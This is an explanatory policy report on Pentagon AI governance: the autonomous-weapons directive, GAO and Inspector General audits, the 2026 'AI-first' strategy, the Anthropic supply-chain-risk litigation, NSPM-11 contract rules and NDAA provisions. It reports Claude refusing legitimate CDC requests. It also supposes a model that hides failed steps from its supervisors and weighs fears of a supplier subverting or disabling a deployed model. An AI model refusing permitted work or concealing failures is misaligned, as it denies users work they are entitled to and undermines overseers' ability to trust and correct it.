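Gallego wanted answers by June 26. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS he had received none. The first and last questions mentioned decision-support systems, which the 2023 directive does not cover, so a full answer would have had to draw on other policies.

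Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite and told NOTUS that the military would want reliable weapons in any case. That is a good reason to expect testing to survive, because commanders don't want weapons that hit their own troops. It is less reassuring about decision support, where errors are more likely to harm foreign civilians and may be hard to trace to the software. Horowitz thought Congress could help by writing into law the human role in decisions to use force.

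The Pentagon's plans for drones could further strain the review process. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and needs authorization from Congress. According to a November 30 memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

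Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". The 2023 directive requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies to test autonomous weapons and submit them for review. Other combatant commands mainly have to use the weapons as approved. If the new command develops its own weapons, the rewrite will need to give it the same duty to test and submit them. Without that change, senior officials would still have to approve the command's autonomous weapons, but nobody at the command would be explicitly responsible for submitting them for review.

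The command aims to field large numbers of cheap drones and adapt them quickly. The 2023 text requires two new senior reviews when a substantial change to an autonomous weapon's algorithms takes it beyond its earlier approval. Engineers might want to change a drone's software every few weeks to keep up with enemy jamming. The three officials could approve a wide range of changes in advance, but the wider that range, the less they would know about the weapon that troops eventually use.

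## Have the Pentagon's responsible-AI policies been carried out?

The Pentagon has only partly carried out its responsible-AI policies, and since January 2026 its leaders have put speed first. These policies matter most for AI that Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover, such as software that proposes targets. Officials started with a list of principles, then tried to turn them into requirements that engineers could build to and testers could check.

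### From principle to requirement

The secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. In brief, they are:

- Responsible: people use appropriate judgment and remain responsible for what the AI does.
- Equitable: staff take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: staff understand the technology and can audit its data, methods and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and staff test it for those uses throughout its life.
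- Governable: the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the next steps in its October 14, 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837). In May 2021 the deputy secretary reaffirmed the principles and added six "tenets" for putting them into practice. The tenets covered oversight, troops' trust in AI, how the Pentagon develops and buys AI, the requirements for each system, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022 divided this work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each to an office. The CDAO had to provide guidance and policies. The military services, agencies and commands, which the Pentagon calls components, had to do much of the rest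 and find the staff for it.

The CDAO also produced a Responsible AI Toolkit, which helps a project team compare its system with the principles and track improvements. The CDAO described the toolkit as voluntary, according to the DoD Inspector General's evaluation (2024) of how the office governs AI.

Suppose the Army wants to apply the "governable" principle to software that marks vehicles in drone video. The principle is too general for an engineer to build from, so under the tenet on requirements, the Army should write more exact ones. For example, an analyst must be able to turn off the marking within five seconds without losing the video, and the software must warn the analyst when a scene looks unlike its training data. Testers can then feed the software footage of snow-covered trucks and check whether the warning appears and the switch works. Once the software is in use, staff would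 compare its marks with what analysts confirm, and turn it off if errors passed a limit set in advance. The principles contain no numbers, so the Army would have to choose the time limit and the error limit itself.

The Pentagon made part of its responsible-AI policy binding for weapons through Directive 3000.09. Project teams working on other AI have more freedom to skip turning the principles into requirements. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo rather than a department instruction, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

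### The Inspector General's evaluation in 2024

The Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found in November 2024 that the CDAO had not finished some of its basic documents. The evaluators had also planned to examine how the office bought and developed AI, but they focused on strategy and policy after finding problems there.

In February 2022, the deputy secretary asked for a directive by June 1, 2022, defining the CDAO's role. Two years after that deadline, the directive and the accompanying instruction on AI policy were still drafts. The CDAO was also still drafting the plan for carrying out the Pentagon's 2023 data and AI strategy. Officials said the directive was late because it needed a lot of coordination across the department and because the office that publishes policy was short of staff. Officials from the CDAO and the chief information officer's staff told the evaluators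 that the lack of policy had caused confusion about the CDAO's responsibilities.

The DoD Inspector General recommended that the CDAO finish all three documents. The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed, but it supplied a newly approved plan for the 2023 strategy, which closed the recommendation on that plan. The Pentagon has since issued the directive, and GAO cited it in 2026 as a source of the CDAO's authority over AI policy.

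The Inspector General evaluated documents and did not test AI systems, so the findings don't show whether the systems were unsafe. But they are consistent with GAO's earlier work. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon's nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the resources they needed or the risks of adopting AI. It also found that the department's AI inventory left out classified work. In a separate review of how the Pentagon buys AI, GAO noted that a framework to help components make decisions was still in draft in May 2025.

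### GAO's audit in 2026

GAO began reviewing responsible AI in September 2024, after a Senate committee asked for a review in its report on the annual defense bill. By April 2026 the Pentagon had finished 35 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort, according to the CDAO records cited in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). One of the first lines completed was for components to appoint or hire responsible-AI leads. A component could do that without changing any AI system, so finishing all 64 lines would not by itself show that military AI made fewer mistakes.

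The main group for coordinating this work, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. For example, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work under the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn what other components were doing while it set up its own oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's account of GAO's audit. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter that sets out who does what or how often it must meet.

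The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was also understaffed. In 2023 the Pentagon authorized ten posts for it, including one for an AI ethicist, but by February 2026 it had filled only three. By then the department had counted 378 uses of AI, and CDAO officials thought the true number was higher. Components are supposed to do most of the responsible-AI work themselves, but their officials told GAO that they needed more access to people who knew the guidelines. The Pentagon may also have trouble finding such people elsewhere in the department. DefenseScoop reported that an earlier GAO audit found that leaders had not assigned anyone to finish defining and identifying the AI workforce.

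Between June 12 and August 14, 2025, GAO also surveyed ten components, including the Pentagon's five military services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included software that recognizes targets automatically.

| Survey topic | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Steps to apply the tenet on governance | All ten had taken at least one |
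| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |
| Requirements that match the tenets | Four said their project had none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |

The components had made more progress setting up committees than changing the projects themselves. The answer about requirements is the most worrying, because engineers can't build a principle such as "governable" into a system, and testers can't check it, until it has been turned into a requirement. The six teams that had identified risks, however, were doing what the policy requires. The four that had found none may have looked less carefully, although some of the ten projects were at an early stage.

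The three "don't know" answers on monitoring are also relevant to whether agencies complied with the 2024 Framework, which was still in force during the survey. If any of the three projects was a high-impact use in a national security system, monitoring was mandatory, and the official who answered should have known that.

GAO warned that ten projects can't show how common these problems are across the department. Even if it had picked the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 12 to 74 percent.

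GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and deal with the division's staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. The Pentagon agreed with both new recommendations by email but, according to NPR, had not acted on them by October 22. That was only eight days after the report came out, but CDAO officials had already told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was restructuring.

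### The CDAO's move

The restructuring began on August 14, 2025, the day GAO's survey closed. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had the CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. Analysts described this as "an effective demotion" in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

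Feinberg argued that the move would bring AI research, engineering and deployment closer together, clarify who paid for important AI platforms, and simplify oversight "while preserving statutory responsibilities". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the CDAO's predecessor, disagreed. He said that taking an office away from the deputy secretary signals to the military that the office's work isn't a priority, whatever the intention.

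Shanahan's concern has some precedent. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said this had reduced its influence. Congress later required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary of defense.

But the CDAO's higher position had not been enough to get the responsible-AI work done. While the office still reported to the deputy secretary, the directive ran late and the council stopped meeting, a break that began under Biden. The later move can't explain those failures, although the restructuring that followed it is one reason the division remains short of staff.

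### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued three memoranda about AI, data and innovation and followed them with a speech three days later, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the AI strategy, sent to senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He set up seven projects to lead this effort. One is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from campaign planning to strikes. Another is to give leading AI models to the department's three million civilian and military personnel.

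Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In AI research, alignment usually means that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the term or estimate either risk. His claim is easier to defend for a chatbot that drafts office emails than for an agent that helps plan strikes, because an agent pursuing the wrong goal could get people killed. The strategy covers both uses but does not set a separate standard for each.

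Hegseth also gave several orders to speed up the work:

- The CDAO must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. This is to be a primary criterion for buying models.
- The CDAO must measure how quickly the seven projects deploy AI, how much people use AI systems, and what effect the systems have on missions. Usage and mission effects will largely decide future funding.
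- The under secretary for research and engineering must set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- The CDAO must bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy.

Hegseth did not order the department to measure how often AI systems fail or how well staff can control them. He also listed testing and certification among the areas where the department had to remove "blockers", which could mean making tests quicker or doing fewer of them.

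The strategy has a section on "Responsible AI", but it does not mention the five principles or the Pathway. In that section, Hegseth rejected AI models with ideological "tuning" and suppliers' limits on lawful military uses, and ordered an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts. He did not repeal the principles. The "equitable" principle is the most likely to change, because officials might treat its goal of minimizing bias as the kind of social ideology Hegseth wanted to remove.

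The new board could waive the principles, the tenets and the Pathway, because none of them is a statute. Unlike the 2024 Framework, Hegseth's strategy doesn't require written reasons for a waiver or limit how long one lasts. The under secretary who runs the board also supervises the CDAO and is one of the three officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins. The same official therefore has to deliver AI quickly and oversee much of the work on making it safe.

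Trump has since limited how far the Pentagon can take this approach. NSPM-11, which he signed five months later, outranks Hegseth's strategy, so the board can't waive the memorandum's requirements on testing, reliability and control.

### Can the Pentagon move faster without losing care?

*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the CDAO, argues that the Pentagon has long used too little AI. In a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth called it unacceptable that staff work and committees took months or years. The strategy also includes an argument about quality, that small teams with one accountable leader would give AI to its users, get feedback within days and fix what went wrong. On this view, newer models are also more robust, so waiting has its own risks.

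The audits support part of this case, since a directive issued more than two years late and a council that doesn't meet don't protect anyone. Some of the changes could also save time with little loss of safety. For example, Hegseth wants offices to accept one another's security approvals, which would avoid repeating the same checks on the same software. But a security approval doesn't show that a model is accurate enough for a new job, and software that marks trucks well in desert video could still fail in snow.

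The audits give less support to the idea that safeguards slowed the Pentagon down. GAO and the Inspector General found unclear responsibilities, too few staff and too little coordination, and the Pentagon's components wanted more expert help. GAO also accepts the Pentagon's original reasoning in the 2022 Pathway that responsible AI speeds up adoption because troops are quicker to use systems they trust. If that is right, leaving seven of ten posts empty could slow adoption as well as weaken safety.

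Neither audit can show whether the new approach has made military AI less safe. The GAO survey ended almost five months before Hegseth issued the strategy, and the Inspector General's evaluation was earlier still. Officials have evidence that the old process worked slowly, but the audits provide no evidence that the new one is equally careful.

The 30-day target will be hard to meet. If a supplier provides a model only on the day of its public release, the Pentagon has 30 days to test it, approve its security and install it. Trump's June order on voluntary early access to frontier models could help if companies take part.

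Fast correction also depends on knowing when a system has gone wrong, but three of the ten components did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system. The Air Force told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics, which makes errors harder to trace. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps said responsible-AI tools were not available in the classified environment. Unless the Pentagon has fixed that problem, its agreements with eight AI companies will give staff on classified networks the newest models without the tools to check them.

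## What can the government and its AI suppliers settle by contract?

The Pentagon can use its contracts with AI companies to demand the tests and information that its own responsible-AI policies leave optional, and the companies can use them to limit what the military does with their models. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out over two such limits, and the lawsuits that followed revealed an unusual amount of detail about their negotiations.

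### What each side can demand

An agency that buys a model can require the supplier to allow independent tests, meet security standards (some of which Congress requires by statute), keep the service running in a crisis, and provide the data the agency needs to check the model or switch to a competitor. OMB's M-25-22 makes some of these terms compulsory for civilian purchases, but agencies buying national security systems mostly have to decide for themselves which terms to include.

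A supplier can limit use in several ways:

- Its usage policy can make the customer promise not to use the model for certain purposes. The supplier has to find out about a breach before it can do anything about it.
- It can train the model to refuse some requests, whatever the contract allows. Refusals can also block legitimate work.
- It can host the model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. It loses that control if it delivers a copy to a classified network.

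Anthropic had little practical ability to enforce its usage policy with the Pentagon. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon had used special "Claude Gov" models through Anthropic's partner companies since March 2025. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the policy by technical means. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitoring could not stop the model. If an analyst had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak.

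### From solicitation to renewal

An agency usually has the most leverage before it picks a supplier, when it issues a solicitation that describes what it needs and invites offers. An intelligence agency that wants a model to flag people for surveillance could require that, in a test on the agency's own data, the model catch 90 percent of threats and flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000. In the earlier example of a million people, that would cut the false flags from 9,999 to about 100.

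While comparing offers, the agency can run this test on each model and negotiate the usage policy and data rights. After the award, its staff can test each new version and monitor errors. At renewal, either side can ask for new terms.

Agencies don't always start with such requirements. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases in depth, including four at the Pentagon. The 13 purchases involved 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. In some cases, companies introduced AI to agencies that had no specific requirements for it. An agency without requirements has no standard of its own to test the product against.

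Some agencies also bought AI as a continuing service instead of a software product. The supplier may be able to change the underlying model, so the agency needs a contract term requiring notice and a new test.

Data rights are harder to get for frontier models. The government can acquire rights when it pays for some or all of a product's development, but private companies paid for most of the leading models. An agency therefore has to bargain for information about training data, and the supplier can refuse or charge for it. President Trump's 2025 orders to buy commercial products where possible make purchases faster, but more negotiations will probably start from the supplier's standard terms as a result.

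GAO also found that the Pentagon and three civilian agencies did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases. Officials said their policies didn't require it. A contracting officer who writes a good clause on testing may therefore have no regular way to share it with other officers. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

GAO's 13 cases can't represent every federal purchase, and the contracts predate the Pentagon's 2026 agreements for classified networks. But the cases suggest that agencies often have the legal power to demand more than they do, and lack the experience to use it.

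Before the Pentagon deploys each new Claude model, it and outside cloud providers test the model's security and behavior, according to evidence the government did not dispute before Lin. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its responses with those of people and with a baseline. Anthropic does not supervise these tests. They can show how often a model makes mistakes or refuses requests in the situations tested, but they can't guarantee how it will behave in a new one. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May 2026.

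### Anthropic's two refusals

The Pentagon at first accepted Anthropic's limits. While those limits were in force, it gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

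On January 9, 2026, Secretary Hegseth made this demand a general rule by requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under such a clause, a supplier can't prohibit any use that the law allows. That could include autonomous weapons, which no US statute bans outright. A supplier also couldn't rely on Directive 3000.09 to limit such use, because violating department policy doesn't always violate the law.

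In emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each refusal. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". If the law does not cover those things, the clause's promise to obey the law gives people little protection from them.

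Michael objected to how exceptions would work. He recalled Anthropic's leaders saying at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack would have little time to wait for the company's approval.

At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because declaring a supply chain risk implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while forcing Anthropic to supply it implies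 that the government can't do without it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

### The measures against the company

The government's response went well beyond ending a contract:

- On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out.
- About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
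- On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. The company received the notice the next day.
- Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

Meanwhile, the government undercut its own case. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here." The military also kept using Claude. In late March, the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reported that US forces had relied on it heavily to choose targets in Iran, mainly through the Maven Smart System. In April, news outlets reported that the Pentagon's National Security Agency had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model.

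### The arguments

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the military fights. A supplier that can rule out lawful operations has power over the armed forces without answering to voters. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, accepted that a company may decline the government's business. But Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses makes it uncertain whether its product will work when needed.

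Anthropic did not claim a right to the Pentagon's business, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. The company argued that it knew its model's failures better than the Pentagon did, and that the government could not punish it for refusing a contract term and publicly explaining why.

The government also argued that Anthropic might sabotage Claude. Michael stated in court papers on March 17 that the company would be reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. But Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Government lawyers later conceded that such access was "not DoW's true concern" and relied instead on the risk that Anthropic would supply a subverted update.

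The evidence for that risk was thin. Michael said an Anthropic executive, talking with another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. But before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The government had a stronger argument about refusals. In 2025 Claude had rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, the episode showed that an honest supplier's safety training can stop a government user from doing legitimate work.

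### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. The federal appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Two of the three judges upheld the exclusion on September 25 in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

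| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The Pentagon acted on the refusal of a contract term |
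| Due process | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Struck down the wider bans and one designation | Upheld the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |

The courts split partly because the statutes are worded differently. Lin had to decide whether a domestic company that openly disagreed with its customer was an adversary likely to sabotage a system. Under the 2018 law, the D.C. Circuit could ask whether "any person" might manipulate a product so as to disrupt its use. The majority pointed out that Anthropic admits it trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had stopped government users more than once.

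The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, and the statutes can't account for that disagreement. Lin cited the continuing negotiations, the lack of any earlier security concern and Hegseth's attacks on the company's "arrogance". The appeals court saw the government as a buyer excluding a supplier that would not accept a term the government considered essential.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent from the appeals ruling that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the law's legislative history shows Congress had other threats in mind. Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of sabotage,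 because a customer can test for, plan around or reject a restriction that the supplier discloses. But the statute also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, which the majority could reasonably read as broader than sabotage.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20 Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

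As of early December 2026, no decision on the request had been made public, so both rulings stood. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Other agencies can still use Claude, and contractors can use it in work for other customers. The effect may be wider in practice. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised defense contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

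### What did other suppliers accept?

Much less is public about the terms that OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI accepted. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had "never raised" the company's concerns. His January instruction covers every contract for AI services, so the three companies' new agreements should include the "any lawful use" clause unless the Pentagon made an exception.

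OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which suggests that OpenAI kept some technical limits on its models. In a leaked internal memo, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called this "safety theater". OpenAI was a rival that had just gained from Anthropic's loss, and outsiders can't judge whether he was right without seeing the full contract.

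A supplier that accepts the clause but keeps built-in refusals may still have a problem, because the model might not do every lawful task the contract allows the military to request. Part of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about Claude would apply to that model too. The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to win its business.

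### The contract rules in NSPM-11

In June 2026, while the lawsuits continued, Trump issued two contract rules for all national-security agencies. The first prohibits suppliers from having "the capability" to block, disable or materially change an AI system without the government's approval.

This is stricter than requiring a promise, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off even if its contract forbids that. To comply fully, an agency would need its own copy of the model or technical controls that stop the supplier from acting alone. Anthropic had already met much of this standard, since it could not access the models it had delivered.

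The rule is less clear about built-in refusals. An agency could treat them as features of a product it tested and approved, or as a way for the supplier to prevent use. The "any lawful use" clause comes from Hegseth's strategy, which binds the Pentagon but not the CIA, and NSPM-11 doesn't include it.

The second rule directs agency heads to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. It also applies to subcontractors. An agency can terminate for default, which treats the supplier as at fault and may leave it owing money, or for convenience, which requires no fault and normally entitles the supplier to payment for work already done.

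The White House did not say how many incidents make a pattern, and the memorandum gives the company no hearing. But agencies must act only as far as the law permits, so a supplier could still challenge a termination for default in court.

An agency can keep such a supplier under a waiver of up to one year if national security requires it, for example to finish an operation or test a model. The agency head must personally report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. A waiver could give an agency time to find a replacement. The memorandum does not address renewals, though an agency that depends heavily on one model may want one.

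### Withdrawing or patching an unsafe model

After delivery, a supplier may discover a dangerous fault, such as that its model sometimes hides failed steps from the people supervising it. The company can restrict the public version at once, but it can't restrict a copy on a classified military network, and under NSPM-11 it should not be able to.

Anthropic can't send a small patch for a Claude model, as a maker of ordinary software would. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon then tests. The supplier can warn the agency, offer a new model and wait. NSPM-11 requires reliable and controllable AI, but it doesn't set a deadline for responding to a warning or require the agency to stop using the model in the meantime.

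The government has good reasons to insist on approving updates. A sudden change during an operation could get troops killed, and a hacker who broke into the supplier could disguise an attack as a patch. In court, the Pentagon's main fear about Anthropic was a malicious update. But a safety fix would also arrive as an update, so an agency that distrusts its supplier may leave a faulty model running for longer.

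The two sides could settle most of this in advance. A contract could require the supplier to report a serious fault within 24 hours and the agency to decide within another 48 hours whether to suspend the model, restrict it or keep using it. If the agency kept using it, a named official would have to accept the risk. The agency would also keep an older, tested version ready. The government would still approve every change, so these terms would be compatible with NSPM-11.

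Withdrawing altogether is harder. A company can decline to renew its contract, but leaving early may breach it. When Hegseth banned Anthropic, he also ordered it to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. A company that repeatedly tried to withdraw models might also show the "pattern of conduct" that leads to termination. Termination would release the company from that contract, as it wanted, but it could also lose other work across the national-security agencies.

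### How far a contract reaches

Anthropic's two limits applied only to Claude. The Pentagon could look for another company willing to allow the same uses, so one supplier's refusal might delay a use without preventing it. An American under surveillance could not have enforced the limits, because they were not a party to the contract.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know which limits exist. The emails and draft terms in the Anthropic case became public because the negotiations failed and the company sued. When negotiations succeed, a company can give up a safeguard without telling anyone outside the deal. Classified work requires some secrecy, but publishing a general ban on mass surveillance of Americans would reveal little to an enemy.

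Contract terms can also change quickly. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic its $200 million agreement with both limits in place and within months demanded that Anthropic remove them. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions in the same negotiations. Neither side needed permission from Congress or had to consult the people the restrictions might have protected.

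## What has Congress put into law?

Congress has written far fewer rules for military AI than the executive branch has written for itself, but a secretary of defense can't waive Congress's rules and a new president can't rescind them. Most of these rules require the Pentagon to write a policy or report on its work, and very few specify what an AI system must or must not do.

### Why the defense bill?

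Congress has passed an NDAA every year since fiscal 1962, according to Bloomberg Government's *Must-Pass Defense Policy Bill in Flux in Congress* (2025). Few other bills pass as reliably, so members who want an AI law often try to attach it to this one. *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the Institute for Law & AI, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act. Many of them are meant to speed up adoption.

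Congress has long used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for more than running the armed forces. For example, the Nunn-Lugar program, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons, began as a proposed amendment to the NDAA (Basumallik et al.). In the fiscal 2019 act, Congress effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress could also use the NDAA to regulate frontier developers, but two recent proposals would have removed legal limits on AI companies. Lawmakers dropped a plan to override state AI laws shortly before they passed the fiscal 2026 act. In 2026, senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

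The main AI provisions now in force differ in how much they leave to the Pentagon:

| What Congress did | Provision | What the Pentagon still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Required reports or notices | Fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 provisions on Directive 3000.09 | Which autonomous weapons to approve, and on what terms |
| Required a policy | Fiscal 2026, section 1535, on advanced AI | What the policy says |
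| Required a standard | Fiscal 2026, sections 1533 (assessing models) and 1513 (security) | How well a model must perform and how strict the security must be |
| Stated a principle | Fiscal 2025 statement on nuclear weapons | How to apply it |
| Forbade something | Fiscal 2026 ban on certain foreign AI products | Which of the other products to use |

### What Congress must hear about autonomous weapons

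In three successive acts, Congress required the Pentagon to keep the House and Senate defense committees informed about Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Congress has not told the Pentagon which autonomous weapons it may build.

In the fiscal 2024 act, Congress required the Pentagon to brief the committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons for it. If the Pentagon met the September 3 deadline for the rewrite that Trump ordered, it owed the committees a briefing by October 3. Some members therefore probably know whether a new version exists, though the public doesn't.

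In the fiscal 2025 act, Congress required yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Some of these weapons need approval from top officials, called senior review, and the reports must include any weapon that received a waiver of it.

Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the secretary to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver, according to the copy of the enacted text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Congress also added legal reviews to the subjects of the yearly reports.

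The duty to report waivers has no end date, and it applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't avoid it by giving the rewritten policy a new number. But Congress hears about a waiver only after the Pentagon has issued it. If the deputy secretary waived senior review of a radar-hunting munition on March 1, the committees might not find out until March 31, and troops could already have used the weapon by then. Section 1061 also does not explicitly require a second notice if officials expect a waiver to last one year but let it run for three. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress add this requirement.

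The larger weakness is that officials have nothing to report under section 1061 when they decide that a weapon fits one of the directive's exemptions, because an exempt weapon needs no waiver. If the rewrite widens the exemptions, Congress could receive fewer notices while more weapons skip senior review. The yearly reports also cover deployments, so they might reveal some of these weapons, but possibly many months later.

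### The statement on nuclear weapons

In the fiscal 2025 act, Congress declared a US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement is weaker than a ban, and it sets no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue. Its main legal value is as a guide for officials and courts interpreting other laws, and as evidence of what Congress wants if a president tries something different.

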